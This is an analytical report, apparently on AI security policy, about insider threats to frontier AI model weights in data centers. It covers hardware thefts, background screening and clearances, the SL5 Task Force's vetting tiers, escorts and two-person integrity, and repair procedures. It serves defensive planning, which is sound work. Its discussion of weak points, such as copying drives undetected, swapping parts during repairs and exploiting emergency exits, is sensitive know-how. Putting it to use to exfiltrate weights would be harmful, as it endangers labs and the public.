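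These thieves seem to want the hardware for its resale value. New servers on a truck have never held a lab's weights, so stealing them doesn't expose the lab's secrets, even when the financial loss is very large. Thieves also take less specialized goods. Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, reports that authorities near Chicago recovered $300,000 worth of copper wire along with $1 million of equipment. A server recovered after several days with thieves could contain an altered part, so a cautious lab would not install it without a thorough inspection, and might prefer to write it off.

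In one case, people with legitimate access allegedly substituted fake equipment for real equipment, though not in a GPU hall. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with helping to send at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they are accused of using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. If the allegations are true, looking at equipment and counting it can fail as an inspection method even when billions of dollars are at stake.

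The other case is much smaller and closer to what a technician could do. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs*, a supervisor took processors, memory and hard drives from Homeland Security computers, replaced them with inferior parts and sold the originals online, causing an estimated $105,800 in damage. This happened in an office rather than a data center, and the motive was apparently money. But the supervisor was a trusted government employee, and an insider who can swap in a worse part could also install one that someone else had tampered with.

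None of the reporting on the 2026 hardware thefts describes a technician, cleaner or guard stealing from a running GPU hall. Such thefts may be rare, perhaps because halls have cameras and trucks are easier targets. Companies may also keep them quiet. A technician caught pocketing a memory module is likely to be fired and may face charges, but the operator wouldn't want to tell its customers, and a single stolen module doesn't make national news the way a hijacked trailer does.

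### How much the record can show

Copying weights is harder to notice than stealing hardware because the original stays in place, and the lab may never find out. RAND reports that most sophisticated, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. RAND warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate the danger.

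Even a lab that discovers a breach may not report it. Most AI companies were not required to report incidents when IAPS published its report. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but outsiders could not check that judgment at the time.

The lack of public evidence of theft has reassured some people more than it should. The Washington Times (2024) reported a second-hand story from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI risks. A security official at a lab had allegedly said that Chinese theft was no concern, because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. Harris and his colleagues were puzzled that anyone would expect spies to display what they had stolen. A state could use stolen weights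 privately, or learn from them and release a model that looked different.

The opposite conclusion also goes beyond the evidence. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report, also from Gladstone AI, which quotes researchers calling lab security "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more cautiously that data centers "may be unable" to resist the most sophisticated attackers. Both are judgments about vulnerability, which doesn't prove that a theft has occurred. Neither report establishes that a state has recruited a technician.

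The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence about criminals than about states. A gang that stole a frontier model's weights would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom, as the Coinbase attackers did with customer data, and either would be hard to keep secret for long. Criminals have therefore probably stolen weights rarely, if ever. A foreign intelligence service would benefit most from saying nothing, so one would expect it to stay silent whether or not it had succeeded.

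A lab's confidence that facility workers haven't stolen data should depend on whether it would notice if they had. A technician who copied an unencrypted drive and returned it to its slot would leave nothing missing, and the repair ticket might look like any other. If the lab has no reliable record of who opened which machine and what changed, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none occurred.

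## Screening contractors before they enter

A lab that might never notice a theft has good reason to keep dishonest people out of the GPU hall by screening people before they get a badge. A technician from a staffing agency typically gets a single background check, which a commercial firm completes within days. Governments screen people for secret work far more thoroughly, and some AI security specialists want labs to copy them.

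Good screening before hiring has some chance of catching an applicant sent by a foreign intelligence service. But the service can also approach a technician who has already worked on the site for a year, and screening can't catch this in advance because the technician had nothing to hide when checked.

### What each step can reveal

Screening starts with identity and the right to work. American employers must complete the federal I-9 form for every new hire and inspect documents that the worker chooses from an official list. Some also use E-Verify, a government service that compares the details on the form with federal records. These checks can expose an invented or stolen identity, but they do little against a foreign government that recruits an American with genuine papers. That is probably the easier way to place someone in a repair job in Wisconsin or South Carolina.

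The screening firm then checks for a criminal record by searching court records and commercial databases under the applicant's name, and it can miss a conviction in a county it didn't search. Most private employers cannot get an FBI fingerprint check unless a law provides for one, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) does for unescorted access to nuclear plants. A criminal record check is useful against thieves but does little to identify spies, because an intelligence service that can choose whom to send will choose someone without convictions.

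Checking employment history and references can expose a false résumé or an unexplained gap. However, many former employers confirm only dates and job titles, and a state can set up a company that answers the phone and vouches for its agent. Applicants also choose their own references. Investigators learn more from former colleagues they find themselves, but finding them takes time, and a junior technician just out of high school has few.

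A credit report shows debts and missed payments, so it is more useful for judging who might accept a bribe than for detecting who already has. But debt is common among people with modest pay, such as many data center technicians and the Coinbase contractors who took bribes, so it is a poor way to identify the few who would sell access. Unexplained wealth would be a better warning sign, but a credit report doesn't show bank balances.

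Ordinary commercial background checks usually leave out questions about foreign ties, which cover relatives abroad, foreign business interests, travel, and contact with foreign officials. If an honest applicant discloses a parent whom a foreign government could threaten, the employer can plan for that risk. But a planted applicant will lie, and a private employer has almost no records that would expose the lie.

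In an interview, a trained investigator can compare the applicant's account with the paperwork and ask about anything that doesn't match. Some applicants also disclose information that isn't in any database. But the investigator can misjudge people, because a spy may have rehearsed and an honest applicant may be nervous.

The last step is rescreening, in which the employer repeats some of these checks at intervals. Only this step could reveal anything about a person whom a state recruited after they were hired. It would have to find a trace such as an arrest, a new debt or an undeclared trip, and it would not detect secret cash payments.

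Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) are similarly pessimistic in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, concluding that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the company's security standard at the time.

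### What a government clearance adds

The background investigation for a US security clearance covers the same steps with much better sources. The applicant completes a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about past homes, jobs, relatives, finances, foreign contacts and travel. Investigators can consult FBI fingerprint files, police and court records, credit reports and the files of other government agencies, and interview employers and neighbors. Lying on the form is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only the job.

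After the investigation, officials called adjudicators decide whether the person is eligible for a clearance. The federal guidelines in the eCFR (1998), the online edition of US regulations, describe this process as examining "a sufficient period of a person's life". They cover contractors' employees as well as government staff, so a contracted technician can hold a clearance.

A lab cannot obtain security clearances for its repair technicians on its own. A RAND report on clearances explains that an applicant must need classified information for official duties and that a government agency must sponsor them. Model weights are a company's trade secret, and their value to a foreign state does not make them classified. Unless a lab does classified work, its technicians cannot get a clearance.

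They would also wait a long time. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 days for Secret among industry applicants in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. Another ClearanceJobs report, based on a third quarter, gives longer times and breaks them down by stage.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
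|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

More than half of the wait for a clearance comes after the investigation ends, which helps explain why official announcements can sound much better than applicants' experience. In its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reported the fastest investigations in over a decade, averaging 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret by the end of the second quarter of fiscal 2026. Those averages cover only the fastest 90% of cases and leave out adjudication.

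The statistics also have errors. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for recruiters, found that the council reported a government-wide time of 104 days for a Secret clearance, then three months later reported 92 days for the same quarter without mentioning the change. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found inaccuracies in the 2024 clearance statistics and found that nobody measured part of the starting phase. An employer can plan on a wait of five to eight months, but probably not on a precise date.

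AI may shorten some of this screening. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the government's largest provider of background investigations, is using AI for many small decisions that it then passes up to a human, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If this works at scale, private screening firms could use similar tools, although they would still lack the government's records.

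A Secret clearance takes 197 days, more than twice as long as the three-month contracts that Google's technicians once had. A lab could avoid this delay by vetting a reserve of technicians in advance, though some would take other jobs before it called them. The government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* describes a similar arrangement, in which workers hold eligibility but get no access until their agency decides they need it.

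Cleared workers also remain under continuous vetting, in which automated searches alert officials to events such as an arrest. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about how DCSA handles these alerts, and that the agency is gathering more data on how it manages and resolves them.

### The SL5 Task Force's private version

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that works with AI labs, data center operators and government specialists to make SL5 security possible by 2028 or 2029. It has designed a substitute for security clearances that a private company can run. The preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the model weights.

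In the March draft, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's. The employer checks it using sources that private companies may lawfully consult. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, interviewers also question the applicant and their references about character and reliability. The interval between screenings falls from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5. People are also rescreened when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring produces a warning.

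Staff take on more obligations at higher levels. From SenL-3, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel. At SenL-5, some restrictions continue after they leave the job. These rules give an employer a reason to act when it discovers an undeclared contact, even if it cannot prove espionage.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort. A lab that wants repair technicians to work there unescorted must vet them as thoroughly as it vets the people who look after the weights. The difference in rescreening intervals between levels would hardly affect short-term workers. A contractor who left after two years would be rescreened once at either the lowest or the highest level, and one who left after three months would not be rescreened at all.

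The government is also changing its own form, the SF-86. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reported that the White House budget office had approved a replacement with different questions on marijuana, mental health and foreign connections. A lab that copies the SF-86 should probably check which questions the government has dropped, and why.

The task force doubts that any private vetting is enough. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but they describe private vetting as "inherently limited". Their first open question is whether it is sufficient for SL5. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. They also have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California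 and Illinois.

The SL5 Task Force updated the standard on June 4, 2026, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*. Its *Personnel Screening* contains what appears to be the newer screening rule, which offers two routes. Under a formal partnership, the government would investigate and adjudicate staff, which the task force says gives the strongest assurance. Otherwise, labs could use the SenL tiers on their own. The rule keeps the 18- and 13-month intervals for this private route but no longer mentions the Private SF-86. The task force also calls vetting at the highest tiers "an active area of research", so labs do not yet have a finished procedure.

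The Government of Canada's *Security Classification Guide* (2022) sets rules for cloud companies that hold federal data. Anyone with physical access to the hardware, including facilities staff, needs "reliability status", as do maintenance workers and guards in sensitive areas. Anyone without it must have an escort. Reliability status involves checks of identity, work history, credit and criminal records. This is close to a good commercial check but follows a government standard.

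Canada requires the higher Secret level, which adds an assessment by the country's intelligence service, only for administrators with unrestricted access through software. The people most likely to touch the machines therefore get less scrutiny for foreign ties than the people who log in to them. This may be reasonable for encrypted government records, but it is harder to justify for AI weights because researchers have shown that a person can attack an open server with cheap electronics.

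### Legal limits on private employers

American labs could not fully copy the government's screening methods even if they had the money, because several laws restrict how private employers screen workers.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies whenever an employer buys a background report from an outside firm, even if the report contains only criminal records. The employer must get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a chance to dispute mistakes. This step protects honest people whom a screening firm has confused with someone else, but a planted applicant can also use the copy to learn which record caused the problem.

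The same law generally stops screening firms from reporting arrests without convictions, and most other negative information except convictions, after seven years. The limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more. The contracted technician job in Moncks Corner pays well below that, while most of the pay range for Google's own, more senior job is above it. A screening firm may therefore be able to report older information about a Google employee than about a contractor in the same data center.

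Many states and cities have fair-chance hiring laws that bar private employers from asking about criminal records until late in the hiring process, often until they have made a conditional offer. Wisconsin, where the Fairwater data center is located, generally lets an employer reject someone over a conviction only if the offense is substantially related to the job. A conviction for stealing computers would surely qualify, but an old one for drunk driving might not. These laws hinder screening for thieves more than screening for spies, who would probably have clean records.

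The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bans most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. One exemption covers companies whose main business is providing guards or other specified security services, if they protect assets such as proprietary information or sites important to national security. These companies may test applicants for protective jobs, subject to conditions and to stricter state laws. A guard contractor at an AI data center might qualify, but a lab that hired its own guards would not, because security isn't its main business. The exemption doesn't allow any employer to test repair technicians.

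Federal law also bars most employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and from turning away citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. There are exceptions where the government imposes a security requirement, but a lab does not qualify for one by deciding for itself that its weights are a national security matter. The lab can ask every applicant the same questions about contact with foreign governments, but a policy of rejecting everyone with family in China would expose it to a lawsuit. Nationality would also be a crude test, since a foreign state can recruit Americans.

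### Why most people flagged would be honest

Even without legal limits, screening for spies has a statistical problem because spies are so rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 applicants works for a hostile state, and that a set of checks catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. These numbers are invented, and 80% is probably generous.

If one in 10,000 people is a spy, and screening flags 80% of spies and 5% of honest people, then screening 10,000 people would flag, on average, 0.8 spies and about 500 honest people. A flagged person would still be more than 99.8% likely to be honest.

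The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, worked through a similar example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined polygraph tests on 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence supported. It then compared a setting that catches most spies with one that avoids false alarms.

| Example | Spies among 10,000 people | Spies flagged | Honest people flagged | Honest people flagged per spy |
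|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented background check | 1 | 0.8 | About 500 | About 625 |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | About 200 |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 10 | 2 | 39 | About 20 |

The strict setting clears nearly all the honest employees but misses eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. Background checks work differently, but they involve the same trade-off between missing spies and accusing honest people.

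A lab could investigate the 500 flagged applicants further. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 25 honest people and 0.64 spies would still be flagged on average. But the mistakes would probably be related, because a cover story that convinces one investigator may also convince the next.

Screening can still help. Under the original assumptions, rejecting everyone flagged would reduce the share of spies from 1 in 10,000 applicants to about 1 in 47,500 of those who passed. But the lab would have to turn away 500 honest people when operators already struggle to fill vacancies. If the checks caught only 10% of spies, the share would fall only to about 1 in 10,600, and the lab would still turn away as many honest people. The benefit depends on how well the checks work against trained agents, which nobody outside government seems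 to know.

Screening works much better against ordinary dishonesty because it is more common. If 1 applicant in 100 had a history of theft and the checks had the same error rates, they would find 80 thieves and wrongly flag 495 people. About one in seven of those flagged would be a thief, which is enough to justify a closer look.

Checks also deter people from applying. A thief with a conviction may apply instead to a warehouse that doesn't check records. An intelligence service has to find someone with real papers, a clean record and a believable work history who is willing to spend months in a junior job, which takes effort and leaves fewer candidates. The council also accepted that polygraphs might deter some people or prompt confessions, even though they are poor at detecting lies. For a lab, a basic records check on everyone is probably worth its low cost, as long as nobody treats a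 pass as proof of loyalty.

### From a background check to a certificate

The calculations assume that somebody carries out the checks. With contracted workers, a lab often has to take this on trust, because the staffing agency decides what the report covers and judges the result. The agency also wants to fill the post, because it earns money when the technician starts work. The service firm and the operator then receive an assurance that the technician has passed.

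The lab may receive the screening result as a single line on a certificate, which doesn't show which counties the screening firm searched, how many years it covered or whether the agency overlooked something. The agency has some reason not to share the full report, since the applicant gave permission for the agency's own hiring decision and privacy law limits what it can do with the contents.

The US military checks more than certificates. STIG Viewer's *Validation Procedures for Security Clearance Issuance* (2025), which reproduces a Defense Department checklist, directs sites to confirm clearances in official databases. Inspectors also check that contract guards "actually have current investigations" at the required level, according to STIG Viewer's *Industrial Security* (2026). Private employers have no equivalent database for checking technicians.

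A 2026 audit found that, even under government oversight, workers at US airports had received security badges before their background checks were complete (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). About 20 airports had failed to enforce the screening rules, and some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them. A supervisor at a data center that needs a crew by Monday would be under similar pressure to issue badges before finishing the paperwork.

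A lab can reduce these gaps through its contracts. It can specify what the check must include, require the operator to impose the same terms on every subcontractor, and audit a sample of the files. It could also ask technicians for permission to receive the results directly from the screening firm. Thiergart and colleagues want security requirements to pass down the supply chain in this way, with attention even to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers.

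However, the more control a client takes, the more it may look like an employer. A joint employer shares legal responsibility for workers with the company that pays them and may have to bargain with their union. The labor board ordered Google to do so in April 2026. Under the board's 2020 rule, joint-employer status depends on whether a client has substantial direct control over matters such as pay, hours, hiring and dismissal. A broader rule from 2023 never took effect because a federal court struck it down.

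Under the 2020 rule, a client controls hiring if it chooses which individuals an agency hires, but not if it merely sets minimum standards. Refusing to let someone continue working under the client's contract doesn't by itself count as control over dismissal. A lab can probably require a certain background check and refuse a badge to anyone who fails it without much added risk of being treated as an employer. The interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5 are harder to keep separate from hiring, because a lab that questions each technician and decides who gets the job is doing much of what an employer does.

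## Limiting what a person inside can reach

A lab that can't be sure whom an agency has hired can still limit what that person can reach. A contractor's badge might open the gate but not the GPU hall, and a technician inside the hall might be able to open only the rack on the work order. These limits apply to every worker, honest or planted, so they still help when a background check has missed something.

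### From the gate to the rack

The restrictions begin before the visitor arrives. Under the *Data Center Controls* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, only an approved AWS employee can request entry for an outside company's staff. The employee has to give a business reason, name the layer of the building the visitors need and set a time limit. Microsoft also makes visitors sign a nondisclosure agreement and get approval from the data center's management before the visit.

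At the perimeter, Microsoft uses tall steel and concrete fences and sends everyone through a guarded, camera-monitored entrance. Google Cloud lists vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection among its defenses. These measures stop strangers but hardly affect an insider with a badge. A campus still under construction needs another barrier around the building already in operation, because thousands of builders are allowed through the outer gate.

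In the lobby, a guard compares the visitor's identity document with the approved request. Microsoft then issues a sticky badge marked "Escort Only", which opens no doors and expires within 24 hours if not returned. Equinix, a large colocation company, sends each expected visitor a QR code, according to its *Entering and Exiting an IBX* (IBX is its name for a data center). Visitors also show photo identification, and regular ones enroll a biometric scan. These checks keep out the wrong person only if the guard turns away an agency's last-minute substitute, even when the repair is urgent.

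The next barrier is often a mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once, where sensors or a guard can check that only one person has entered. EdgeConneX, another colocation operator, can text visitors a mantrap code that works for only 60 seconds. It also uses anti-passback, which normally means a badge used to enter can't be used to enter again until it has been used to leave, so a worker can't hand it back to a friend. AWS requires people to badge out of its server rooms as well as in. These doors are the main obstacle for an insider whose only task is to let someone else in.

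In the SL5 Task Force's March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call the protected areas of a building Red Zones. Any system with network access to the lab's protected information has to be in one. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, even where pipes and cables pass through. Black Zones have no network path to the protected information, and a building can contain both kinds of zone.

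Good zoning keeps most workers away from the computers. ServeTheHome, a technology site, noted in an article on Google's security layers that such facilities typically have employees who have never been on the data center floor. If the switchgear, batteries and chillers are in a Black Zone, electricians and mechanics can do most of their work there, though they still have to go to the racks to work on liquid-cooling pipes.

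Locks can separate machines within the hall. Colocation customers often rent a cage, a locked enclosure around their racks. Equinix puts a camera inside each private cage, pointed at the door. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center*, Google plans for an attacker who already has legitimate access to the floor. It removes or disables exposed ports on its machines and encloses some racks behind alarmed doors. Farag and Plybon (2023) wrote in *Building core strength* that Google opened these enclosures only to staff with a valid, time-limited reason. Google's May 2024 list of controls omits this restriction, so Google may have changed its practice.

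A drive that can hold a whole model fits in a pocket, so what people carry matters as much as where they go. Microsoft screens everyone with a full-body metal detector when they enter and leave the data center floor. Yet it lets visitors bring phones into the server rooms for emergency calls and notes, as long as they don't take photographs or plug the phones into anything. Enforcing those limits depends on an escort who is paying attention. Thiergart and colleagues ban all wireless devices from Red Zones, which a guard can enforce at the door.

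Technicians also need tools, which set off metal detectors and can hide other things. A strict site would keep its own tools in the hall so that nobody has to bring any. Manufacturers' engineers are harder to handle because they rely on their own diagnostic equipment. Microsoft requires management approval for maintenance equipment brought in from outside. A lab could go further and provide a laptop that never leaves the building, with the manufacturer's software already installed.

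Spare parts need similar control when they arrive and when they leave. Microsoft staff check each arriving component against its ticket and scan it into an inventory, and two members of the operations team supervise any storage media leaving the secured space. Guards at Equinix may search bags. Anyone removing equipment they did not bring in that day must have it listed on a service ticket, according to Equinix's *Platform Security*.

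Access should end when the work ends. AWS revokes it when the approved time runs out. Microsoft grants it for a limited time and reviews its access list every quarter. Equinix deactivates a person's access after 365 days without a visit, unless the customer removes it sooner.

Giving access an expiry date matters more for contractors than for employees. AWS automatically revokes an employee's access when Amazon's personnel system records their departure, but a contractor's departure appears first in an agency's records. When TEKsystems cut its team at Fairwater "effective immediately", somebody had to tell the operator which badges to cancel. If nobody reports a departure, a badge that expires with the work order still limits how long the former technician can get in.

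### Escorts and two-person integrity

The SL5 draft has a much stricter rule for Red Zones. Only people with SenL-5 clearance, the highest tier of private vetting, may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times (two-person integrity). Someone with SenL-5 clearance must continuously escort everyone else, and the lab must log everything the escorted person does. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly apply these escort and logging requirements to vendors and to staff at SenL-4, one tier below.

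The rule leaves some doubt about how many escorts a visitor needs. If an escorted technician counts as an authorized person, one escort is enough. But then a dishonest escort could be alone with a technician who doesn't know what the escort is allowed to touch. The safer reading is that two SenL-5 staff must accompany every visitor, which doubles the staff hours each repair takes.

Two-person integrity works because it leaves a spy needing an accomplice or a distracted partner. How a lab assigns the pairs matters a lot. Suppose 100 people hold SenL-5 clearance and two of them secretly work for the same state. If a computer pairs people at random, any given pair has a 1 in 4,950 chance of being those two. With four pairings a day, they would work together about once every three and a half years. If staff choose their own partners, the two could work together every day. The federal security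 guidance that the SL5 draft builds on also suggests rotating people through two-person duties to make collusion harder.

Published rules at large companies are looser, although they cover ordinary customer data, and a company may have stricter private rules for particular halls.

| | Thiergart and colleagues | Microsoft | Equinix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter unescorted | Only SenL-5 staff | Employees and contractors with an approved business need | Anyone to whom the customer's administrator gives that permission |
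| Who accompanies visitors | SenL-5 staff | A Microsoft employee or an approved designee | The customer can authorize its own people to bring guests |
| Phones and cameras | No wireless devices | Visitors may carry phones but not take photographs | No photography without permission and an Equinix technician |

Microsoft decides who enters its data centers, while Equinix lets customers make many of the decisions about their own visitors. A customer's administrator can give someone permission to enter without an escort, to bring in unregistered guests without booking a visit, or to remove hardware without an outbound ticket. Guests still have to show identification to the guards. A lab that rents from Equinix could give nobody the guest and hardware permissions and book every visit individually. But other tenants in the building can be less strict, and their guests may use the same lobby and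 corridors. The administrator's account also needs strong protection, because anyone who controls it can approve an intruder.

### Replacing a part in a GPU server

If a GPU server in a protected hall has a faulty network card, a strict repair procedure would combine the escort rule from the SL5 draft with practices that the cloud companies describe separately.

| Step | What happens | Does the technician's honesty matter less? |
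|---|---|---|
| 1. Move the job | Software transfers the server's work to another machine | Not by itself, but the lab can now shut the server down |
| 2. Erase the keys | The lab deletes the server's encryption keys and stops it from requesting new ones | Yes, because the drives are now unreadable |
| 3. Power down | The server loses power and its network connection, and its memory empties | Yes, because no weights remain in memory |
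| 4. Admit the technician | Escorts bring the technician to one unlocked rack for the length of the work order | Somewhat, because other machines are harder to reach |
| 5. Exchange the part | The technician installs a spare that other staff chose and checked | Only a little, because the technician has the server open |
| 6. Hold the old part | Two staff members seal it, record it and keep it for destruction | Yes, because the technician can't leave with it |
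| 7. Test before readmission | The lab inspects the server and checks its hardware and firmware before issuing new keys | Somewhat, because tests catch some tampering |

The lab puts most of the protections for the weights in place before the technician enters. By the fourth step, a thief who opened the server would find empty memory and encrypted drives without their keys. The 2025 attacks on confidential computing would also fail, because they need a running machine.

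The order matters because a broken server may not respond to commands. If it can't erase its own keys, the lab can still cut the power, which clears any keys held only in memory. The lab also has to keep the master copies in a separate system that will reject the server's next request. A failed drive may be impossible to wipe, but destroying its key makes the contents unreadable. AWS retains control of storage media that held customer data until it has securely decommissioned them, and Microsoft requires some equipment to be destroyed on site.

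Some old parts carry an identity as well as data. A processor that can sign attestation statements can still do so after a technician removes it from the rack. The lab should therefore take the processor off its list of trusted machines that same day, rather than wait until it is destroyed.

The fifth step is the weakest. A technician with an open server could attach a small device, damage a connector or install a card other than the one on the ticket. Choosing the spare at random from a locked store makes it harder to prepare a substitute in advance, but it doesn't stop someone from swapping cards by sleight of hand. The lab has to rely on the escorts and the inspection that follows.

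The other servers in a large rack may keep running while the technician works on one, and they still hold keys and weights. The lab can lock each server separately or shut down the whole rack. Shutting down a 72-GPU rack to replace one card would be expensive, so many operators would probably accept the risk.

Google has automated parts of this process for unexpected intrusions. If a rack door alarm goes off and a sensor detects an open server, Google's systems can stop sensitive programs, wipe their data, isolate the rack from the network and move the work elsewhere. Google Cloud concludes that an attacker who reaches a machine therefore can't extract any data. That is probably too confident, since it assumes that the sensors work and the wipe finishes first. Automatic wiping also gives a saboteur an easy way to interrupt work, because opening a few doors could be enough. AWS's *Data Layer*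 describes servers that warn staff of attempts to remove data and shut down after a breach.

These steps shift much of the need for trust from the technician to the engineers who control the keys and the job-scheduling software. There are fewer of these engineers, and the lab is more likely to employ and vet them itself.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented failure of escorting happened over video calls. In July 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department computer systems for nearly a decade. The department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. To get around this, Microsoft hired Americans with security clearances as "digital escorts".

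An engineer in China would take a support ticket, meet an escort on Microsoft Teams and send commands, which the escort copied into the government's system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of these interactions each month. It advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, while technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

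As a result, many escorts could not understand what they were supervising. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts "would have no idea" if a program named as a server repair tool did something harmful. He said their presence did provide "a recording and a witness".

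Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data, that escorts received specific training, and that its other safeguards included internal review of requests and automated code checks. A former vice president who helped develop the system called the remaining risk minimal. These safeguards may have caught things that the escorts missed. The escort quoted by ProPublica expected a malicious update to be discovered eventually, but did not know whether that would happen before it did damage.

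Microsoft adopted the arrangement largely because of cost. Defense officials had suggested that it hire US citizens to maintain the system directly. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, told ProPublica that this would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". A lab that finds it too expensive to vet enough skilled technicians could easily make the same compromise.

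Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report. In August the Pentagon sent the company a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation, ProPublica reported. In September the Pentagon changed its rules for cloud companies. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they give access to (Dudley, *Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation*, 2025). Logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted, along with the commands they run (Nextgov, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025). In December a new law barred people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems, ProPublica reported.

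The case is good evidence that the supervision was weak, but nobody has shown publicly that any of the engineers misused their access. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

Microsoft's security plan mentioned "escorted access" but not China or foreign engineers. John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the department, told ProPublica that it was a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A lab that reads "all visitors are escorted" in an operator's contract should ask who the escorts are, whom they work for and what they know about the equipment.

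### How much an escort can see in person

The skills gap between escorts and the people they watch also exists in physical work, and for some visitors it is unavoidable. A manufacturer's field engineer will normally know more about the machine than any escort from the site's staff. American government guidance on maintenance already called for escorts at restricted sites to be technically qualified as well as cleared, according to ProPublica. The escort rule in the SL5 draft specifies the escort's clearance but no technical qualification, and someone vetted to look after model weights may know little about server hardware.

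In some ways, escorting works better in person. Even an escort without much technical knowledge is fairly useful against theft and wandering, because they can see a technician walk to the wrong rack, open a second server or pocket a drive. A technician also handles one machine at a time, whereas a malicious command can spread to thousands.

Physical escorts also have disadvantages compared with digital ones. Microsoft's digital escorts entered the commands themselves, so they could stop and ask for help before anything happened. In a GPU hall, the visitor does the work, and substituting a part may take seconds. Digital commands also leave an exact record that an expert can study later, while a camera might show only the technician's back, and a substituted part can look identical to the original.

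An escort can be useful without knowing as much as the manufacturer's engineer. The lab could give the escort a list of the expected steps, tools and serial numbers, and tell them to stop the work if anything differs. For an unusual repair, one of the lab's hardware engineers could watch by wired video link, though this would need an exception in Red Zones, where the SL5 draft bans video-conferencing equipment. The escort also needs the authority to stop a job, because an agency worker on $18 an hour may hesitate to interrupt a senior engineer while an expensive rack sits idle.

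### Emergencies

All these controls slow people down, which is dangerous in a fire. The federal guidance in the SL5 draft warns about using two-person authorization where safety requires an immediate response. Building codes generally require that people can get out without a badge, so a mantrap must release its doors when the fire alarm sounds. A crowd leaving through emergency exits also won't stop at a metal detector.

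An insider could set off an emergency alarm to get out without being searched. AWS's server-room doors sound an alarm when someone opens them to leave during an emergency, but this only alerts the guards that people are leaving. A site could gather everyone at a fenced assembly point, count them and search them before they go home, but only after everyone is safe and the injured have received care.

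Firefighters have to enter quickly, and no lab can vet them in advance. An escort can follow them only if it is safe to do so. The better protection is to make the machines less valuable before the crew arrives, by stopping the jobs, deleting the keys and cutting the power. Cutting the power may also help with the fire. Afterwards, the lab can treat every machine in the area as if a stranger had opened it, and test each one before restoring its keys.

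A coolant leak usually threatens equipment more than people, so operators have more choices about how to respond. If the site has leak sensors and remote valves, they can shut off the affected loop and its servers from a control room, and a repair crew can then enter under the normal rules. Without remote valves, someone has to enter the hall immediately, so a site that follows the SL5 draft would need two SenL-5 staff on every shift who know which valve to close.

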